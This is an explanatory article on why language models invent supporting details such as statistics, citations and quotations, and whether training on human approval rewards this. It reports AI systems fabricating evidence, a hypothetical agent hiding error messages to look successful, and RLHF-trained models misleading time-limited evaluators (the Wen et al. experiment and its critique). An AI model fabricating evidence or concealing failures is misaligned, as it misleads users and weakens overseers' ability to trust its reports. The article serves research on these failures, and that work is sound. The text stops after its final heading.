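# Fabricated details that language models invent to support wrong answers

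## What a fabricated specific is, and how models are trained on approval

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but some of their answers are wrong. A wrong answer often includes supporting details, such as a percentage, a date or a quotation, and sometimes the model has made them up. Researchers usually call such inventions "hallucinations", a word that covers almost any false output. The narrower term *fabricated specific* means a concrete, checkable detail that a model states without any basis in a source or fact. These details can also affect training, because developers train models partly on human approval, and people may approve an answer because of details that nobody has checked.

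*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a clear case. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude, a model from Anthropic, to summarise a research paper he had co-written. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018), reports on poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. Twenty-six group members and nine scientists took part. Illingworth and Jack interpreted the poems to learn how participants experience environmental change. They did not measure memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong publication year, 2019.

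Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. He remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. He does not make clear whether Claude had the full text or only a title to work from, so the source of the number is unknown, and one anecdote is not enough to establish how common such numbers are. The definition of a fabricated specific does not depend on motive, so the 27% would qualify whether the model filled a gap in its knowledge with plausible content (confabulation) or stated something it internally represents as unfounded in order to gain acceptance (strategic fabrication).

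### Kinds of invented detail

Statistics are the most familiar kind of fabricated specific. The wrong year in Claude's summary is a fabricated date. Invented names often appear in court filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions on AI-generated errors, includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York in which lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited a nonexistent decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Invented quotations have appeared in print. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an incident report with an AI-written summary, concerns a book called *The Future of Truth*, whose author acknowledged the errors. A mechanism is a stated cause or process. Claude's summary would have invented one if it had also credited the memory gain to some named pathway in the brain.

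References combine several of these details: authors, a title, a journal, a year and an identifier. They are also the easiest to check, because a program can compare thousands of them with library records. There are no such records for mechanisms, and checking one takes someone who knows the field. This is one reason so many of the available counts concern references. Rates for references may not apply to figures or mechanisms.

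Even for references, "invented" is a matter of degree. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for programs that verify citations, defines a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all of its essential fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, counts a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the entry contains verifiably false information. A citation of Illingworth's paper with the year 2019 would arguably meet the definition in *CiteAudit* but not the one in *Testing Our Foundations*.

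The numbers can vary greatly with the definition used. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) grades the citations that its matching program could not verify. Of these, 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% loosely resembled real work, and only 6.0% resembled nothing on record. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. One is an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a volume, page range and identifier. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 66% of Ansari's collection were total inventions and 27% were partly corrupted. Much of the gap between 6% and 66% probably comes from the samples, because *How LLMs Cite*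 started from every citation a program failed to match, whereas Ansari started from citations already known to be fake.

### Four faults that look alike

To a reader who does not open the source, the following faults are indistinguishable.

| Fault | What a reader finds on looking for the source |
|---|---|
| Invented source | No such document exists |
| Altered quotation | The document exists, but its wording differs from the words in quotation marks |
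| Misgrounded claim | The document exists, but does not support the claim |
| Repeated falsehood | The document exists and contains the figure, but the figure is false |

A single text can contain several fabricated details. For the *Mata* filing, Charlotin lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. When the court challenged the lawyers, they submitted copies of the missing opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more bogus citations. Asking a model for its source is therefore a check only if somebody then finds that source independently. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that even models with real search results invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

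The Illingworth case combines a misgrounded claim (the paper is real but does not support the statement) with a fabricated specific (the 27%). One can occur without the other. For example, Illingworth now mostly sees summaries that report a correlation as a cause or present a limitation as a key finding, even though every name and number in them may be right.

Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of court incident up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. Fabricated citations may rank first partly because they are easier to catch. Opposing counsel can quickly show that a case does not exist, but needs legal argument to show that a real case fails to support a proposition.

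A repeated falsehood differs from the rest because the model has invented nothing. Comparing the answer with its source cannot expose an error in the source. If a model copies a false figure from a web page, a reader who opens the page will find the figure there and may well be satisfied. Retracted research poses a similar problem. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes work by Mike Thelwall, Irini Katsirea and colleagues, in which models failed to flag retracted or discredited articles when asked to evaluate their quality.

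### The stages of training

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict text across a very large collection of documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order dated September 1 and the weekday on which 2009 began. A base model readily produces names and dates because its training text is full of them, and the training objective does not separate a true date from a plausible one. Developers can choose the training documents, but nobody checks individual details in the model's output.

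All training after this is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors produced the human data, including example answers for about 13,000 prompts. Someone writing an example answer can look up each detail before including it. Lambert reports that stronger models now do most of this writing, so any checking is left to whoever filters their output.

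Next, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. This is the only training stage in this recipe where people judge the model's own answers, so it is the only one where a rater could look up an invented name or figure. Whether raters do so depends on their time, pay and instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data, and reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often not correct, since it only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, even if those are all wrong too.

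Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For each pair of answers, training minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer that the rater preferred, r_l is the score of the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 2, for instance, means that the reward model gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A reward model of this kind cannot open a source, so it can score an invented percentage below a real one only if something in the text gives the invention away.

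In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the model to increase

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

on average. Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and β sets its strength. No human labels enter at this step, so nobody checks a detail before it earns its reward. The whole procedure from ratings onward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

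In practice, companies repeat the cycle with fresh ratings, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a single pass. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). For tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as much of mathematics and coding, developers often leave out preference tuning entirely (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Such a program does not necessarily check every name and figure in the surrounding prose. Other models now supply many of the ratings, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI ratings used to train the latest models is not public.

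After a model is released, the reader is the last person who can check its answers. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. Some products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can be used in later training whether or not the voter checked the answer.

### False positives

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score it receives in training. Its key measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right.

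Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and raters accept 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The approval rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%, although only half of the answers are right. If further training of the model leads raters to accept 80 of the wrong answers and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 85% and the false positive rate to 80%, while accuracy stays at 50%. The false positive rate differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 60 out of 150, or 40%, in the original example.

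The measure does not show why raters accepted an answer. An invented statistic or a smooth argument may have persuaded them, or they may have run out of time. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Checking two figures at Illingworth's rate of two minutes each would exceed that limit, although these evaluators did not have to search for the passage.

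### Frequency, persuasiveness and checking

How often models invent details, how convincing the inventions are and how often anyone checks them are separate questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. On frequency, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as its base model, GPT-3 (21% against 41%), on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. On persuasiveness, Wen and colleagues observed that their models tended to fabricate evidence both before and after RLHF, but that evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. The findings are compatible, since training could make inventions both rarer and harder to spot.

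People can also check less as mistakes become rarer. Illingworth worries about this, and reports that models have more or less stopped giving him references that do not exist. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 contain an invented figure and readers look up six of those figures, so four go unchecked. If a better model cuts the ten to five but readers look up only one, four still go unchecked.

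## Why unchecked approval could reward invented detail

Training on approval would encourage invention if invented details, on average, raised the ratings of the answers that contain them. Take a wrong answer and add a made-up statistic to it. Suppose the statistic raises the answer's chance of approval by g when nobody checks it and lowers that chance by l when somebody does, and that raters check such details with probability q. The average effect on approval is

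(1 − q)g − ql

which is positive whenever

q < g/(g + l).

With illustrative values of g = 0.2 and l = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, so inventing details raises the average chance of approval as long as raters check fewer than 40% of them. At a checking rate of 10%, the invented statistic adds 15 percentage points to the chance of approval on average, while at 60% it subtracts 10 points. If raters punish inventions more severely, they can check less often. Raising l to 0.8, for example, lowers the threshold to 20%.

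The reward model probably makes checking less effective than this. It cannot look anything up, so it usually scores real and invented statistics alike, based on how raters have responded to such statistics on average. Suppose half of the statistics in the rated answers are real, and real ones raise approval by g whether or not anyone checks them. With the same illustrative numbers, raters would have to check 80% of statistics before the reward model stopped giving higher scores to answers that contain them. The penalty for drifting away from the supervised model might cancel a very small gain, but making invented figures somewhat more common need not involve much drift, because base models already produce them readily.

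Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the more general case of raters who see only part of what a model has done. They prove that RLHF then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the raters, given their beliefs. If that isn't the behaviour that is actually best, the trained model must lead raters to overestimate its performance ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real performance to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or both. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. A human who sees no message has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the human thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training favours hiding it. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted, although the human was also a mathematical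 model.

Raters who never look anything up can therefore still discourage invention by distrusting unverified details, which lowers g. In theory, the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

### Looking supported and being supported

Researchers call this kind of failure *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal (a proxy) in a way that leads to poor performance on the goal itself. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

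J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. For example, an owner wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), but achieves less of what the owner wants (1 against 2).

For invented details, the proxy is whether an answer looks supported, and the true reward is whether it is supported. Suppose a model has real sources for 60 of its 100 answers. One policy is to cite those 60 and admit to having no source for the rest. Another is to cite the same 60 and invent sources for the other 40, which scores higher on the proxy, 100 to 60. If the true reward counted only real sources, both policies would score 60, and a tie does not meet the definition. The definition is met if an invented source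 counts as worse than none. For example, deducting one point for each invented source lowers the inventing policy's true reward to 20, while the other policy stays at 60. Some deduction seems reasonable because a false reference can mislead a reader in a way that a missing one cannot.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacks that exploit a flawed reward signal from those that exploit bugs in the training environment, and unchecked invention fits the first kind. But a proxy easily counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every possible randomised policy counts, two reward functions are always hackable unless one is constant. Hackability therefore shows only that training could reward invention.

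*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that RLHF produces "structural indifference" to truth because raters prefer confident, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. In the terms used above, this assumes that g is large and q is close to zero. DeVilling measures neither and relies partly on examples, such as a model that states the time in Tokyo and concedes, when challenged, that it has no access to a clock. A model could make that mistake without any approval training. Full indifference is also hard to reconcile with the drop in invention that Ouyang and colleagues measured in InstructGPT.

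### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

The best-known theoretical work on why models state falsehoods so confidently, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), concerns test scores rather than human approval. It first shows that base models would make errors even if their training text contained none. A model can learn some regularities, such as spelling, from examples, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can only guess a birthday it has not seen.

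Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often the model will face facts it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that has learned to match the statistics of its training text will state dates for those people too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability,

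error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from those of the training text. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

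The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary and unrelated, and it applies only to calibrated models. A model that answers what it knows and otherwise says "I don't know" can avoid these errors entirely, so OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable. An earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, had the odder limitation of defining a fact as anything in the distribution of training documents, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

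Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a birthday scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score at any confidence above zero. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

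Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with 80% confidence then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with 70% confidence loses 0.2.

The checking threshold also applies to benchmarks. They check every answer, so the chance of being caught is the chance of being wrong, 1 − p. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering has a positive expected score when that chance is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Ordinary benchmarks subtract nothing for wrong answers, so guessing raises the expected score even though every answer is checked. Human raters may penalize an invented detail heavily if they find it, but inventing details can still raise expected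 approval if raters rarely check.

However, the argument by Kalai and colleagues only partly applies to supporting details. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives no extra points for an invented quotation that supports it. Their argument explains why a model would guess a birthday, but not why it would also cite a nonexistent parish register to support the guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, tested whether models respond to stated penalties for wrong answers. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering. They still overestimated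 how often they were right, and a better scoring rule does not by itself correct that.

### The capability account

The rival explanation is that the model lacks the fact and produces the most likely-looking text instead. If most sentences of a certain kind contain a percentage, the model supplies one. This explanation doesn't depend on approval, and the theorem about facts seen once describes exactly this situation.

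The capability account can also explain why invention might increase after pretraining. During supervised fine-tuning, a model may have to imitate an expert's answer that contains facts it never learned, so it may learn to state specifics it has no basis for. *PRISM* (2026) summarises a growing body of research that makes this argument. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models' invented answers resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples, which suggests that relabelling those examples can teach a model to say "I don't know". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that rewriting the example answers to match what the base model knew reduced hallucination, but the model then covered fewer facts and refused more questions it could have answered.

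If a model invents more details after supervised fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that approval caused the increase, especially because raters have not yet judged the model's own answers at that stage.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Naboulsi (2026) contrasts the two accounts in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and argues that if capability alone explained invention, it should depend only on how hard a real citation is to produce. The table extends this reasoning to four kinds of evidence, taking each account in its simplest form.

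| What changes | Incentive account | Capability account |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Invention rises once training rewards approval | Invention stays level, or rises during supervised fine-tuning if the examples demand unknown facts |
| The user asks for sources | Invention rises because approval now depends on having sources | Invention rises only because the model has more references to produce |
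| The user allows "I don't know" | Invention falls because admitting ignorance costs less | Invention falls only where the model can detect that it lacks the fact |
| The reward, with the same starting model | Invention follows the reward | Invention changes little |

The prompt experiments are fairly weak tests. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, but acknowledged that ordinary instruction-following could explain this. A model trained to comply with requests will supply two references when asked for two, whether or not it knows any. The results of giving a model permission to abstain are also ambiguous, because permission changes both which text is most likely to follow the question and which answer would please the user.

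Changing the reward is a much better test of whether reward causes fabrication, and Naboulsi concludes that only this kind of experiment could show that it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning reduced wrong answers, and that moderate rewards did so without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So the reward can affect how often a model guesses. But this experiment based its rewards on verified answers, so it does not show whether human raters reward invented support in practice.

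Several other observations fit both accounts, since both imply that models will invent more about obscure subjects, that access to real sources will help, and that inventions will resemble genuine details. Neither account requires the model to represent its inventions as false, because training can reinforce a habit without that. The accounts could also both be true. A gap in knowledge may leave a model with no real details to give, and the reward may then determine whether it invents some or admits the gap.

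We can't derive the sizes of g, l and q in real training from theory. Checking rates have been measured in some settings, but a low q alone doesn't show that inventing detail raises expected approval, because g could be close to zero or negative if raters distrust oddly precise figures. The values probably also differ between kinds of detail. If the incentive account is right, training on approval should reduce invented references more than invented mechanisms, which are harder to check.

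## The main training experiment and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a model with RLHF and paid people to judge its answers from before and after the training. They use the term *U-Sophistry* (the U stands for "unintended") when a model gets better at persuading people it is right without getting better at the task, and its developers did not intend this. In *I-Sophistry*, researchers deliberately cause the misleading behaviour, for example by instructing a model to deceive. A later critique argues that the experiment is closer to I-Sophistry than Wen and colleagues believed.

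### Design

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built on long passages of fiction, journalism and other nonfiction. The questions have clear answers. When Pang and colleagues let people read a whole passage without a time limit, the majority answer of three readers was right 93.5% of the time. But skimming is often not enough to find the answers. On about half of the questions, most readers who had only 45 seconds per question chose a wrong answer.

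Each question originally had four options. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one that readers had voted most tempting. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small base model from Meta, on 531 example answers with arguments. "Before RLHF" therefore means after this supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison leaves out any effect the fine-tuning had.

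They then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, taken from an earlier experiment on AI debate. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers.

The human evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly on ten practice items, particularly people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For each question, evaluators saw the passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They had to skim, because finishing an average passage in that time would mean reading about 1,300 words a minute. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They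 did not know which model had written the argument, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Evaluators gave their confidence in the model's answer as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only values above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. The false positive rate can therefore rise when evaluators move from being unsure to mildly agreeing, even if none of them switch from thinking an answer is wrong to thinking it is right.

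Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each comparison. The models from before and after training were both right on about 100 of them and both wrong on about 100, and only one model was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the results to make them representative, except for the false positive rate, which they calculated only on the questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per reward model. Both models defended the same wrong answers on those questions, so the trained model cannot look more persuasive merely because it failed on trickier ones.

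### Human results

| Measure | Task-specific reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Correctness | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With the general reward, it was about 52% before training and 50% after. Evaluators did little better than chance even before RLHF, and with the task-specific reward they did worse than chance after it.

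The figures also show what kind of mistakes the evaluators made. Accepting a wrong answer raises both approval and error, while rejecting a right one raises error and lowers approval. If correctness did not change, the increase in wrongly accepted answers is therefore half the sum of the increases in approval and error. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted (6.0 + 15.6)/2, or 10.8, more wrong answers per 100 and rejected 4.8 more right ones. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply finding every argument more persuasive. With the general reward, they accepted 8.4 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about one fewer right answer.

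The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and for 76% with the general one, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.003). Evaluators also used their full three minutes on both models, so they do not seem to have become lazier. However, the significance tests only address variation between evaluators, so they can't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally persuasive model.

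In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with the human-derived rewards. Evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "not sure". Since only the reward differed, this suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the earlier arguments persuasive. However, the test covered only 160 of the 250 questions.

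In a separate programming task, a model earned reward for passing two simple tests, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program it wrote. Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 points and the share of incorrect programs they accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%, while the programs' correctness barely improved.

### Invented evidence in the arguments

The models fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Wen and colleagues found the later ones more convincing, based on examples and evaluators' comments. They did not count fabrications, so their experiment does not show whether RLHF made them more or less common. The increase in false positives is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in the share of arguments with invented evidence.

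Their main example is a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct option is that this could improve the publications overall. Both models chose the other option, that publishers would have more funds. Before RLHF, the model argued in general terms, without figures, that open access cuts costs and attracts more submissions, which bring in fees.

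After RLHF, the model supported the same wrong answer with purported quotations from the passage. In one, John Houghton and Peter Sheehan calculate that a transition to open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. In another, Robert Kiley and colleagues estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. An evaluator agreed with the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct.

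Only part of this is fabricated, though Wen and colleagues present it as fabricated statistical evidence. The passage is a chapter from a book on open access, and the Houghton and Sheehan quotation reproduces the chapter's opening almost word for word. That quotation is a misgrounded claim, because it describes a gain to the national economy, not income for publishers. The Kiley quotation appears to be invented, since the chapter contains nothing like it. The chapter mentions a study of Australia, but reports that the benefits of open access were 51 times greater than the costs.

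The Australian figures are inconsistent with each other. If $25.8 million were 0.03% of GDP, the country's economy would be worth $86 billion, less than a tenth of its actual size. A rater could have noticed this without opening the passage. Checking one detail against the passage, however, gives little protection when a model mixes real details with invented ones. A rater who looked up the Houghton and Sheehan figures would have found them there and might then have trusted the Australian ones.

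In the comments that Wen and colleagues publish, evaluators object that evidence is irrelevant, that it supports the other option, or that an argument contradicts itself. None objects that a quotation is missing from the passage. These are a few selected comments, so they cannot show how often evaluators checked quotations against the passage. But they fit the idea that people with three minutes judge whether evidence would support the answer if it were genuine, and do not get to checking whether it is.

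The trained model's arguments also improved in ways that did not involve invented details. They were more consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. They also included real but selective quotations, which, Wen and colleagues note, can mislead even an evaluator who checks them against the passage. In one example about types of open-access journal, the trained model convinced evaluators with reasoning that read smoothly but contained a fallacy and left out the supporting evidence. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes, so we can't tell how much of the rise in false positives came from better inventions.

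### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the main challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025. A version appeared at ICLR 2026, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems when they examined its code. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment reveals little about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

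The most serious problem is that the reward models did not receive the passage during reinforcement learning. They received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they had to judge both the answer and the quotations from clues in the wording.

The language model saw little more of each passage than the reward model did, because the training code cut passages to their first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer its question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. In most cases, then, the language model had to argue for an answer without seeing the relevant text, and the reward model had to score the argument without seeing any of the passage.

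The open-access example fits this account well. The Houghton and Sheehan figures are on the first page of the chapter, but the discussion of redirecting funds comes about twelve pages later. A model given only the opening would have had those figures but nothing relevant to the question.

The task-specific reward may have made the problem worse. The judges in the earlier debate experiment also lacked the full passage, but a program checked the quotations for them, so they had good reason to be persuaded by the ones it confirmed. A reward model trained on their verdicts could learn to favor quotations, and then score invented ones just as highly because no program was checking them any more. This is an untested inference from the design.

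Chandna and colleagues add that the paper does not mention these features of the setup. This is slightly too strong, because an appendix table omits the passage from its list of the reward models' inputs. But the table also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave that model a shortened version, so most readers would probably have taken the omission for shorthand.

They also argue that the model's only effective way to earn more reward was to guess and then invent a convincing justification. Correctness improved in the run that rewarded correct choices, which is some evidence against this. If that run used the same shortened passages, which Wen and colleagues do not specify, the model could still learn something about which options tend to be right. The 86–88% estimate also depends on GPT-4o's judgement and on a strict standard, since the prompt asked whether the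 shortened text settled the answer unambiguously. Even if the true share were much lower, the reward models still could not have checked a quotation.

### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues first reran the original code with the general reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Each of their trained models also chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues released earlier chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always defends B will be wrong on roughly half of the questions, and on those it will have to argue for a false answer.

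They then repaired the setup by giving the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to about 72%, the opposite of what the original experiment found, and the reward rose with it. They also describe the rise as going from 36% to 70%. The lower starting point is below chance, probably because it counts answers that the length limit cut off.

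However, Chandna and colleagues changed more than the passage in their repair. They replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B because the older model could not handle passages this long. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original model had chosen an answer first and then argued for it, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions.

The new instructions told the language model that a fact checker would compare its quotations with the passage, and that it would lose points for any that did not match. They also told the reward model not to trust unmatched quotations. Chandna and colleagues do not list such a checker among their changes, and it is unclear whether one ran during training. If it did, the repaired run added a direct penalty for invented quotations as well as restoring missing information. If it did not, the threat of a check may still have influenced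 the language model, and the reward model could in principle have made the comparison itself.

To separate these effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. They also report that "reward hacking", which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in this run. But by their account, reward still rose while accuracy stayed flat. Wen and colleagues reported essentially the same pattern, with human approval in place of reward, so this run is weak evidence that the model had stopped learning to persuade.

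The rerun covered only one of the three settings in the original paper. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward, and for programming they only examined how much text the code cut off. They cite limited computing resources, since each run used eight high-end processors for about three days. Most importantly, they did not have people judge any answers. They measured accuracy and a reward model's score, which can't show whether the repaired model's wrong answers were more or less convincing to a human reader.

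Fluri is also a co-author of *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on deception and similar behaviour in AI often overinterprets results because of weak experimental designs and too few causal interventions. Both sides of this dispute are open to that criticism. Wen and colleagues compared different rewards, but in a setup that made it difficult to succeed honestly. Chandna and colleagues improved the setup, but changed several things at once and did not measure human judgement.

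### Realism and intent

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with the critique. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the passage to imitate supervision by real raters, who cannot check every argument against a long article in limited time. They add that shortening long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it.

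The argument about limited time is partly right but overstated. A hurried rater can still look up one quotation, and the evaluators in the experiment had the passage in front of them. But there was no checking at all during reinforcement learning, so the result comes from an extreme case and doesn't show how much occasional checking would reduce the effect.

On intent, Wen and colleagues point out that they never instructed the model to deceive, gave it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They had designed flaws into the reward, but had not trained directly for the effect on human evaluators. They also found that a probe of the model's internal activations, which detects deliberately trained misbehaviour, did little better than guessing on their models. They concede that intent is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere. For invented evidence, whether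 the behaviour is called intended matters less than the training conditions. A developer could leave the source out of the reward model's input by accident, to save money or as part of an experiment, and the model would face the same incentive in each case.

### Where the finding still applies

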